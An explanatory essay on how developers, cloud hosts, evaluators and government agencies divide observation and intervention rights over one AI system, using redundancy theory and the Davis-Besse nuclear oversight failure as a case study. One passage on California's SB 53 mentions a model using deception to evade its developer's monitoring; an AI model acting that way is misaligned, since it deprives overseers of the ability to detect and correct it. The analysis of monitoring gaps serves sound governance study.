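# How government and private overseers divide monitoring and intervention over one AI system

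## What it means for several authorities to oversee one system

Several bodies usually oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system in public use. The company that built it keeps logs and runs safety filters. Another company may own the computers it runs on. Outside specialists may test it, and government agencies may have powers over it under laws on consumer protection, medicine, transport or national security. Usually none of them sees everything the system does, and the one that sees the most may have no power to switch it off.

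Shared oversight is much older than AI. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), describes a US food safety system involving fifteen federal agencies and a financial regulatory system involving five. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether such overlap is wasteful or protects against one agency's failure. Engineers have separately worked out how much safety a backup part adds to an aircraft or a reactor. Both lines of work apply to AI, though most of the theory is about government and many of the bodies that oversee AI are private.

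An overseer is any public or private body that monitors a system or can restrict it. An overseer's mandate is its purpose and the legal or contractual limits on what it may do. The developer trains or builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use; one firm may do both. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests or investigates a system without owning or regulating it. Governments also test systems. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work.

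### Seeing, stopping and telling

Suppose a company trains a chatbot and offers it to the public. The company rents servers from a cloud host and contracts with an independent evaluator. A consumer agency polices deceptive and harmful products. A security agency worries that the chatbot could help somebody attack a power grid.

Each of these five overseers may hold an observation right, which is a right to see the system's logs, behaviour, test results or internal records. The depth varies a good deal. Somebody who can only type questions into the public website sees behaviour. Somebody with the logs sees what a million users asked and what they got back, and internal records show what the developer knew and when. An intervention right is a right to change, restrict, suspend or withdraw the system. A reporting duty is an obligation to pass certain information to another overseer within a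 set time. For the invented chatbot the three might fall out like this:

| Overseer | What it may see | What it may do | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, test results, training records | Retrain, filter or withdraw the chatbot | The consumer agency, if serious harm occurs |
| Cloud host | Computing load, traffic, complaints of abuse | Suspend the developer's account | The developer, under the hosting contract |
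| Independent evaluator | A test version and the logs the developer hands over | Nothing | The developer; the public after an agreed delay |
| Consumer agency | Records it demands in an investigation | Order changes, or ask a court for a ban | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| Security agency | Results of its own secret tests | Order restrictions on security grounds | A few officials with clearance |

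Four of the five overseers can take the chatbot offline, so they have concurrent authority, meaning that two or more overseers hold the same kind of right over the same system. The evaluator has no power to stop the chatbot, though it may know more about the chatbot's faults than anyone else outside the developer. The host can shut the chatbot down in minutes despite knowing little about what it tells people.

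Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a similar distinction but define the terms more narrowly. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs and aim to prevent failures. "Oversight" happens afterwards or at the level of policy. It detects failures, repairs them and gives people reasons to avoid further ones. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find weaknesses, counts as oversight because finding a weakness is separate from removing it. Their main practical point is that oversight can prevent harm only if somebody also has control. They add that an overseer must understand the system well enough to recognise a failure in the logs, a condition that legislators easily forget.

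Reporting duties require the body that monitors a system to inform the body that can intervene. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an AI incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, and that no single actor sees all of them. Automated monitoring also has gaps. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

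Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, requires a report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European definition of an incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, while the Californian one also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has yet been harmed. A developer can therefore be required to report an event to one government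 but not to another.

### Why legislatures give several agencies a say

Legislatures seldom decide outright that two agencies should do the same job. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) attributes much of the duplication in US government to congressional committees. Each committee creates programmes to defend and extend its jurisdiction, even if another committee's agency already runs something similar, and its procedural powers make the duplication hard for the full chamber to undo.

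Freeman and Rossi give further reasons for overlap. Lawmakers may want the expertise of more than one agency. They may also hope to make regulatory capture, the bending of an agency to the interests of the industry it regulates, more expensive, since a firm must then lobby several agencies. Agencies that share a field may also watch each other and report problems, which spares Congress some of the work. A member of Congress can take credit when a shared programme succeeds and blame the other committee's agency when it fails. Some overlap is accidental, resulting from statutes passed decades apart or from a court ruling that extends an old law to a new problem.

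Political bargaining can also produce overlapping authority. Freeman and Rossi adapt a model in which the House, the Senate and the President must decide who will set emission standards for cars. Each wants a different balance between strict standards and protection for established manufacturers. An environmental agency or a transport agency acting alone would choose a standard that at least one of the three likes less than having no new law, though the two agencies would err in opposite directions. If the agencies share the power, the three can expect a compromise between those standards, and all three would prefer some of the possible compromises to the status quo. Creating a new agency might work as well but costs more. Shared power can therefore be the only deal available, although the model doesn't guarantee that the agencies will reach the expected compromise.

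Whatever its origin, overlap tends to last because agencies, committees and the groups that benefit from it all defend it. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, suggests a more favorable reason that it lasts, which is that voters may find it easier to hold politicians to account when agencies of different capacity carry out the same policy.

Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" for all this, since the agencies rarely do literally the same thing. They prefer "shared regulatory space" and distinguish four types of it, each of which has a counterpart for the chatbot:

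- Overlapping functions, where two agencies have essentially the same task. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, with somewhat different remedies. The consumer agency and the security agency would overlap in this way if each could punish the developer for leaking users' data.
- Related assignments, where agencies do the same kind of work on different products. The Food and Drug Administration sets safety standards for most food, but the Department of Agriculture does so for meat and poultry. A medicines regulator might likewise take the chatbot's health advice and leave its shopping advice to the consumer agency.
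- Interacting assignments, where agencies with different missions have to cooperate. Border guards work on land that other officials manage for wildlife and grazing. The consumer agency may want the developer to publish a flaw that the security agency wants to keep secret until there is a fix.
- Concurrence, where nothing happens unless every agency agrees. A power line across federal land may need approval from many bodies, any of which can block it. A law might make the chatbot's release depend on both agencies' signatures.

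Consultation duties, one of the tools for managing such spaces, vary widely in strength. At the weak end, a statute provides only that an agency "may consult" others, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may when it registers a pesticide. Stronger versions require an agency to ask for advice, or to publish its response to that advice. When it licenses hydropower, the energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it can show that doing so would conflict with its legal duties. The Endangered Species Act gives the wildlife agencies something close to a veto, because federal agencies must consult them about major projects and risk penalties and defeat in court if they ignore the answer.

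Agencies also write agreements among themselves, usually called memoranda of understanding, which settle who takes the lead, who shares which data and who pays. Most are short, and courts generally cannot enforce them. Freeman and Rossi describe one that failed. In 2006 nine US agencies agreed to speed up approval of power lines on federal land, with the Department of Energy as coordinator, but applicants still had to go from agency to agency. In 2009 the agencies signed a second agreement with new lead agencies, timelines and a single shared record, which at least addressed the reasons for the delay.

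Joint rules bind agencies more tightly, because the agencies issue one text and the courts can hold them to it. The highway safety regulator already governed vehicles' fuel economy when a 2007 Supreme Court decision let the EPA regulate their greenhouse gas emissions. The two agencies then wrote a joint rule for cars.

Merging agencies does not necessarily end overlap or disputes between them. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after 2001, but jurisdictional disputes over drug trafficking continued. In *Functional Government in 3-D*, Camacho and Glicksman (2013) argue that reformers repeatedly confuse how centralised authority is with how much it overlaps and how well its holders coordinate. They cite President Obama's 2012 proposal to merge six business and trade agencies, which was meant to fix overlap and poor coordination by centralising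 authority, even though the new department's four divisions would seemingly have overlapped too.

An alternative is to divide authority by function. Two agencies that deal with the same firms do not duplicate each other's work if one gathers information and the other sets standards. For the chatbot, a legislature could give one body the observation rights and another the intervention rights. The second body would then depend on the first body's duty to report, because it would see only what the first passes on.

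### Overseers with contracts instead of statutes

The tools Freeman and Rossi describe depend on the agencies belonging to the same government. Congress can order two agencies to consult each other, and a president can pressure the agencies' leaders. Neither has that leverage over a cloud host or an independent evaluator, whose powers come from a contract or from direct control of the hardware.

A contract gives an evaluator only the rights the parties agreed to. The evaluator may test the version the developer supplies, for the weeks the contract allows, and may publish what the confidentiality clause permits. It cannot demand documents as an agency can in an investigation. The developer can decline to renew the contract if it dislikes the findings, which gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable that a tenured inspector lacks. However, a court will enforce a contract, so an evaluator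 with a well-drafted agreement has more enforceable rights than an agency relying on a memorandum with another agency.

Technical access works faster than law. The host can suspend the chatbot without a hearing, a published reason or an appeal to a judge. These safeguards may slow an agency down, but they protect the party it acts against. The consumer agency may have full legal authority to take the chatbot offline, but it can only do so by ordering the developer or the host to act. In an emergency, the usefulness of that authority therefore depends largely on how quickly a private firm complies.

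The developer is an unusual overseer because it profits from the product it monitors. Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and standards nonetheless give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems. There is no obvious alternative, because those organisations have the operational data. But the evaluator, the consumer agency and perhaps the security agency may then all work from records that one interested party selected.

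### Whether more overseers make a system safer

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The paper opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy. He argued that cutting every duplicate part of a public organisation makes it fragile.

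Landau also argued that a government that tries several approaches at once, and keeps them separate, can compare the results. One with the fewest possible parts has nothing to compare, so its errors stay hidden. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this argument to American weapons buying, where the Pentagon committed to a single fighter programme, the F-35, and had no rival to compare it with. If two evaluators test the chatbot separately and disagree, they learn that at least one of them is wrong.

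The insurance argument rests on multiplying the monitors' miss rates. If two monitors each miss 10% of the chatbot's faults, independently of each other, both will miss a given fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A third such monitor lowers this to 0.1%.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the monitors fail independently. If 30% of each monitor's misses instead have a shared cause, such as a logging error that hides some conversations from both, then both monitors miss the same 0.3 × 10% = 3% of faults. Each also misses another 7% independently, so both miss a further 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%. The total is about 3.5%, more than three times the 1% for fully independent monitors. Adding a third monitor that reads the same logs reduces the total only to just over 3%, and adding a hundred more would not bring it below 3%.

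When several overseers miss the same problem for the same reason, that is a common-cause failure, also called a common-mode failure. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, studied such failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and reported that it is generally difficult to assess how much they reduce the reliability of redundant safety systems. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, recalls a well-known example, a DC-10 accident that destroyed the one part of the fuselage through which all three of the airliner's redundant hydraulic lines ran.

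Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, turned this into a general warning. After the attacks of September 2001, US experts urged nuclear sites to hire more guards, and Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure. An extra part can itself cause a failure that disables the whole system. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying when the first one stops, but each added engine may also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. People also shirk when they know that others are on watch, which psychologists study as the bystander effect. And they overcompensate, taking more risks because they believe the system has become safer.

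Adding overseers could plausibly make an AI system less safe in three ways. Each outside body that receives a copy of the system's internal files is another place they can be stolen from. An evaluator who knows that two agencies will also test the system may test it less thoroughly. A developer with four outside reviewers may release a riskier version than it would without them.

It is much less clear how strong these effects are. Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one careless, but cites no investigation that established this. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made security fall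 as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the force more vulnerable to one. In the model, however, infiltration becomes more likely when the force outgrows its managers' capacity to supervise it, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that this capacity never grows.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made the same complaint about Sagan's own numbers. Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force fails only when every guard fails, one guard gives 75% protection, two give 84%, four give 76%, and six give none. Bunn instead had each additional guard multiply every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then rises to about 92% with five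 guards and never falls to zero. A larger force can also improve protection directly by requiring that no one perform a critical task alone. Bunn concluded that nobody could settle the question from first principles and asked for data from mock attacks.

That verdict seems right for shirking among AI overseers too. The common-cause argument is stronger, because it assumes only that overseers share a source of data and nothing about their psychology. It is also hard to count overseers as spares for one another. Ghaffarzadegan mentions a reply to Sagan by George Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards were redundant parts, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The chatbot's overseers are even less interchangeable. If the security agency fails to notice that the chatbot can help attack a power grid, a consumer agency that looks for false advertising will not catch the mistake.

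Unlike engine parts, government overseers respond to incentives, so adding one can change how hard the others work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political principal, such as a legislature, deciding how many agencies to put on one task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work or what policy to pursue. Redundancy helps the legislature when the agencies' preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency already shares roughly the legislature's aims, because each agency may leave the effort to the others, and several can then achieve less than one. A legislature that can take the task away from a disappointing agency may not need a second one. So a legislature that trusts its consumer agency to oversee chatbots should hesitate before adding another body with the same powers.

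The legal scholar William Buzbee described a political version of the same trap in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). When a problem falls partly under many regulators and squarely under none, the regulator who moves first spends its own money and staff and faces industry's anger alone, but shares the credit. Citizens do not know whom to petition or blame. Each regulator may therefore find it sensible to wait, much as each herder on a common pasture finds it sensible to add another cow. Freeman and Rossi cite Jason Marisam, who even called abdication the most common result when a legislature gives two agencies the same task. Buzbee's argument suggests a modest remedy, which is naming one regulator as responsible for moving first, even if the others keep their powers.

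### How many must agree before anyone stops it

Overseers who share power may fail to act or may act too often. Which danger is greater depends partly on the rule for combining their decisions. Suppose five independent bodies review the chatbot. Each wrongly wants to stop a safe system 2% of the time and correctly identifies a dangerous one 90% of the time.

If any one of the five overseers can stop the system, at least one of them will stop a safe chatbot by mistake about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). If all five must agree, they will stop a dangerous chatbot only when every one of them spots the danger, which happens about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A majority rule does far better than either on these figures.

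| Rule | Safe system stopped by mistake | Dangerous system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may stop it | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | Almost never | 59% |

Few real arrangements work by majority vote. Bodies with separate mandates act separately, so when several have the right to intervene, the first row usually applies. When agencies must agree before imposing a restriction, the arrangement resembles the last row. Requiring unanimity has the opposite effect when approval is needed before release. If all five must sign before the chatbot goes on sale, any one of them can keep it off the market, so the first row applies again.

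Shared causes of error also change these numbers. If 30% of each body's misses come from one common source, the any-one rule catches about 97% of dangerous systems instead of practically all of them. The unanimous rule improves from 59% to about 67%, because bodies that read the same evidence tend to miss the same systems, which leaves more systems that they all catch. Agreement among overseers is therefore weak evidence that they are right unless they looked at different things.

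### Four ways in which it goes wrong

An oversight gap is a risk that no overseer watches or can act on, often because each assumes another does. Suppose a bank builds the chatbot into its own app. The developer assumes the bank reads the conversations, and the bank assumes the developer's filters catch anything serious. The consumer agency knows that an evaluator tested the chatbot and does not ask whether anyone tested the bank's version.

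Two overseers with valid powers can give conflicting orders. For example, a consumer agency might tell the developer to preserve all logs for an investigation while a security agency tells it to delete those that contain instructions for an attack. The developer cannot obey both, and unless a statute or an agreement ranks the two agencies, it will probably obey whichever one can impose the harsher penalty.

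Overseers may also fail to share information with those who need it. An evaluator that finds a flaw may tell only the developer. A security agency that finds the same flaw in a secret test may not tell the consumer agency, which continues to rely on the developer's assurance that the tests went well. Confidentiality clauses, secrecy rules, fear of lawsuits and rivalry between offices all discourage sharing, though some of them exist for good reasons. To detect the failure afterwards, a reviewer has to compare when an overseer learned of a danger with when it passed the information on, because an overseer that waited from March until June may still have met its formal duty.

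Finally, the right to intervene does not depend on how much an overseer knows, so the least informed body may be the one that acts. The cloud host may suspend the chatbot over a single complaint, while the evaluator, whose tests show the complaint to be mistaken, has no say in the decision. Under an any-one rule, a single badly informed overseer can cause most of the mistaken stops. Suppose four of the five bodies keep their 2% rate of mistaken stops, while the fifth, which sees very little, is wrong 20% of the time. A safe chatbot then goes offline by mistake 26% of the time, mostly because of the fifth body.

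## Nuclear reactors under a government inspector and an industry inspector

Commercial nuclear reactors in the United States have had both a government overseer and an industry overseer since 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses the reactors and keeps inspectors at every plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after that year's accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also sends inspectors. The company that operates a plant is mainly responsible for running it safely. In March 2002, with all three in place for two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid.

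### What each overseer can see and do

The operator sees the most. Staff at a typical plant write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The operator must give the NRC complete and accurate information. It can shut the reactor down whenever it chooses, and its licence sometimes requires it to. For example, it must shut down within 36 hours if it finds coolant leaking through the pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold the hot, pressurised water around the fuel). But it loses money every day the reactor is off.

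The NRC's resident inspectors work permanently at the plant. Some AI companies have begun to imitate this by placing outside evaluators inside the firm. In 2003, most nuclear sites had two resident inspectors and about 12% had one. These inspectors can walk through the plant and read the operator's reports, but there are far too many reports to follow up on them all, so they concentrate on the equipment the NRC considers most important to safety. Staff from the NRC's regional offices and headquarters also carry out inspections.

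The NRC has strong intervention rights on paper. It can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, and at the time of Davis-Besse it could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day. It seldom goes that far. In the 28 years to 2004, it ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after discovering control room staff asleep on duty. More often it sends operators a bulletin, which requires them only to reply.

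INPO cannot order utilities to do anything. Membership is voluntary, though every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors data from the plants continuously and sends teams to inspect them. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". After an inspection, INPO gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the heads of the other utilities learn it. They have a selfish reason to pressure a poor performer, since an accident at one plant can ruin the business of all of them. Germany, for example, gave up nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

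Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as peer pressure. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Good practice may also pay for itself by preventing emergency shutdowns, since an INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is evidence about reliability, which usually but not always goes along with safety. For example, Davis-Besse was still producing electricity in February 2002 with a hole almost through its reactor lid.

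### What the NRC and INPO tell each other

The two bodies have had a written agreement since 1981. Dircks (1981) told the NRC's commissioners in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship* that all parties had signed it. The agreement covered collecting operating data and feeding the lessons back to plants. US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, too many for any one utility to study, so INPO screened them centrally, along with reports from abroad, to pick out the significant ones. The NRC reviewed this screening programme in the early 1980s.

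Later versions of the agreement are broader. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) provides for exchanging experience, information and data on plant safety and security. Under another version, signed in 2013, the parties hold an annual public meeting about training, which Salgado (2018) summarised for the NRC. The division of labour goes furthest in training. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

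INPO does not publish its evaluations of individual plants. The usual defence is that secrecy makes people candid. An engineer who has botched a repair is more likely to admit it to a visiting colleague from another utility if the admission will not lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. It allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily, partly because agencies would receive less information if the people who volunteer it could not rely on confidentiality.

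Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition opposed to a reactor in New York State, complained in a letter to Senator D'Amato that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO and did not want to duplicate INPO's work. Yet INPO, the coalition said, had no duty to share its findings with the NRC and barred the public from seeing its reports. The lack of a duty to inform the NRC seems the more serious problem for safety, because a regulator that inspects less when a private body is inspecting needs to know what that body finds. Keeping the reports from the public is also a problem, because nobody outside the industry can check whether INPO's inspections work. The argument that secrecy encourages candour is plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing confidential evaluations with published ones.

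### The warning signs at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie that cools its fuel with pressurised water. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Hot coolant that leaks out normally flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but if the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel very quickly. The lid of the reactor vessel, or vessel head, was an 80-ton cap of carbon steel about six inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, so a cracked nozzle could drip acid onto the part of the vessel that was hardest to inspect.

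GAO traced four signs of such a leak in the years before 2002:

| Sign | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unidentified source | 0.06 gallons a minute or less, 1995 to mid-1998 | Up to 0.8 in mid-1998; 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | New filters about once a month | Clogged hundreds of times, 1998 to 2002 |
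| Rust | None noted | Iron oxide in the filters in 1999; rust-coloured acid on the vessel head in 2000 |

FirstEnergy knew about all four signs. It found and repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the leak rate stayed well above its old level. It made cleaning the coolers routine. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, its staff did not remove all the acid from the head because the restart schedule limited their time. The company still recorded the work as finished. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, it had also put off a modification that would have let workers see the top of the head properly, so they had to look through openings of five by seven inches.

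The resident inspectors knew about the leakage, the coolers and the filters too. A FirstEnergy official said he showed one of them a report in 2000 with photographs of the rusty deposits. The inspector did not remember it, but told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. The other resident inspector would have assumed the same. Neither had received training on boric acid, according to notes from an NRC *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002).

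The resident inspectors told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but the regional branch chief said that he had never heard about the acid in the coolers and filters. The region sent headquarters only what it considered important. The regional inspector who covered the 2000 shutdown did not know of the NRC's own bulletins and letters on boric acid corrosion. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, and good performers got fewer inspections and questions.

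INPO's evaluations are confidential, so it is harder to know what its inspectors saw. They may have missed the leak, or they may have noticed it and failed to persuade FirstEnergy to look for the source. Better inspectors would address the first problem, and stronger powers or a duty to tell the NRC would address the second.

### The shutdown order that the NRC drafted

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the circumference of several nozzles. If such a crack grows far enough, the pressure can blow the nozzle out of the reactor's head and drain coolant from the reactor. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 pressurised-water reactors. The NRC asked the operators of the twelve most vulnerable to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Operators had to shut a reactor down to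 inspect its nozzles adequately.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) reconstructs what happened next. By November, ten of the twelve plants had inspected or agreed to inspect. The NRC gave another plant nineteen extra days, which left only Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling, due on 30 March 2002. It sent photographs of the head from earlier shutdowns as evidence, but NRC staff found them too poor to justify an exception. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer were already known to have cracked nozzles.

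On 16 November the NRC's director of reactor regulation forwarded a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. The accompanying memorandum stated that running the plant beyond that date without an inspection was "unacceptable". The NRC's lawyers had no objection, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November.

Six days later a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft and asked whether the company could offer anything to avert it. The company sent a list the same afternoon, offering to shut down by 16 February 2002, lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. At a public meeting on 28 November, FirstEnergy also presented an estimate that between one and nine of its nozzles were leaking, although its licence allowed no such leakage.

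NRC staff met afterwards and voted twice. The first vote was on whether to accept the offer, and three of the twelve to sixteen people present preferred to issue the order. In the second, everybody agreed that a nozzle blowout or other serious safety event was not likely before 16 February. The director accepted the offer the next day, but the NRC did not write down its reasons for a year. One official later described the company's measures to GAO as "window dressing", and it emerged that FirstEnergy had meant to give the emergency cooling job to an operator who already had other duties.

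The NRC's risk estimate counts against the decision. According to GAO, the staff put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the core. Together these give about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the added risk of 1 in 100,000 at which the NRC's guidance generally called for refusing a change. NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted more elsewhere. The NRC's written assessment put the added chance of core damage over those seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000. The officials later denied using this figure, but GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support the denial. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher than estimated, because the calculation left out corrosion of the head.

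Workers found the corrosion by accident. Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February, and the inspection turned up 24 cracks in five nozzles. In early March, as a machine withdrew after repairing one of them, the nozzle tipped sideways because the steel that should have held it upright had corroded away. The cavity was about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep, and only about three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel lining held back the coolant. The lining, which was not designed for that, had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

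The Inspector General then concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had largely driven the delay, and that staff had informally demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for the commissioners that most of the findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the bulletin had always allowed operators to argue for a later date, that the staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe, and that the cracks proved to be within the range the staff had predicted. An official in the Inspector General's office told ENR, a construction industry magazine, that the office stood by its report but had not concluded that staff sacrificed safety.

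Meserve is right that the argument in November was about cracks and that the staff judged the cracks correctly, but this is a weak defence because the staff were confident about a reactor head whose condition they did not know. GAO found no records that could settle the question of money. It sided with the Inspector General on the standard of proof. The NRC wanted direct evidence of a leak, which only a shutdown could provide. FirstEnergy's president had told the director that the plant would close voluntarily if NRC staff remained unconvinced, so the NRC could have obtained a shutdown with a telephone call.

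### Which failures had a common cause

Redundancy protects against failures that have separate causes, as some of the failures at Davis-Besse did. FirstEnergy rushed the cleaning to stay on schedule. The NRC's regional office had no senior engineer assigned to the plant for most of the year ending in June 1998, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Rules the NRC adopted in 2000 barred inspectors from including minor issues in their reports, so the reports stopped mentioning the leak.

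But fixing these problems might not have helped. GAO doubted that a full staff of inspectors would have pursued the signs, and NRC officials said they would have acted on fuller information only if they had thought it significant. They would not have thought so, because they, FirstEnergy and the rest of the industry wrongly expected leaking coolant to flash to steam and leave harmless crystals, and routine inspections to catch a leaking nozzle long before it did much damage.

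The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) traces this belief to studies that groups of reactor owners produced in the early 1990s. The NRC agreed with them in 1993 without independently checking several key assumptions. From then on, the operator and the regulator were effectively one overseer for this danger. They also shared the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute for unidentified leakage, so a rate of 0.2 gallons a minute did not cause concern. The nozzle beside the cavity was probably leaking only about 0.025.

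INPO could have supplied a second opinion, but its position in the industry made that less likely. The utilities own it, and its inspectors share the industry's training and experience. INPO also screened the industry's event reports for lessons, so if it underrated the early corrosion cases, every plant that relied on its screening would tend to underrate them too. This is an inference from how the arrangement works, and nobody has shown that it happened.

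Several of the NRC's failures came from relying on FirstEnergy. The two NRC inspectors who worked at the plant every day assumed that the company would clean the reactor head. After the NRC cited the plant in 1999 for a corroded valve, its inspectors approved a plan to improve the acid control programme but never checked that FirstEnergy had completed it.

Some people held a different view. After a French plant found a cracked nozzle in 1991, France required inspections with the insulation off at every refuelling, and its operators began replacing vessel heads. Japan replaced its most vulnerable heads before finding any cracks in them. Tests had shown that boric acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year at leak rates too small to measure directly, and some people inside the NRC knew the results. One inspector trained on those tests would probably have been more useful at Davis-Besse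 than several additional inspectors who shared the common view.

### What changed, and the position in 2026

The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed until March 2004, by which time the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The company also paid $28 million in fines, and the NRC continued its extra inspections until 2009. For other plants, the NRC accepted 49 of its task force's 51 recommendations. From February 2003 it required much more thorough examinations of vessel heads, and it began teaching inspectors about boric acid. GAO thought another case of severe head corrosion was unlikely.

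The NRC was less willing to change how it makes decisions. GAO asked it to write guidance on when to shut down a plant, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was enough. GAO also wanted it to assess safety culture, meaning whether an organisation puts safety ahead of production. The NRC objected that this would involve it in managing the plants, but in 2006 it revised its oversight process to take account of safety culture.

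INPO concentrated on safety culture from the start. In 2002 it warned utilities in a confidential report that putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem in the industry. It considered this the root cause at Davis-Besse. The public learned of the warning only because somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times* (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). INPO's spokesman would not discuss the details. Two years later INPO published principles for a strong safety culture. The leak supports both sides of the argument about secrecy, because INPO was blunt with its members in private but did not intend the people living near their plants to hear the warning.

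By 2026 the NRC was relying more heavily on INPO. It was following White House instructions to cut back oversight and move resources to licensing. Camacho reported in April that Nieh had defended many of these plans, including one to inspect power plants less, by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. INPO's strict inspections are much of the reason to believe that, but they cover only companies that choose to join.

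Nine companies were in a Department of Energy programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026, but only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven other companies and expected more to join as their designs became plants. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another company in the federal programme, said the company needed to better understand what oversight the NRC would create for very small commercial reactors before committing to INPO's framework.

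## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

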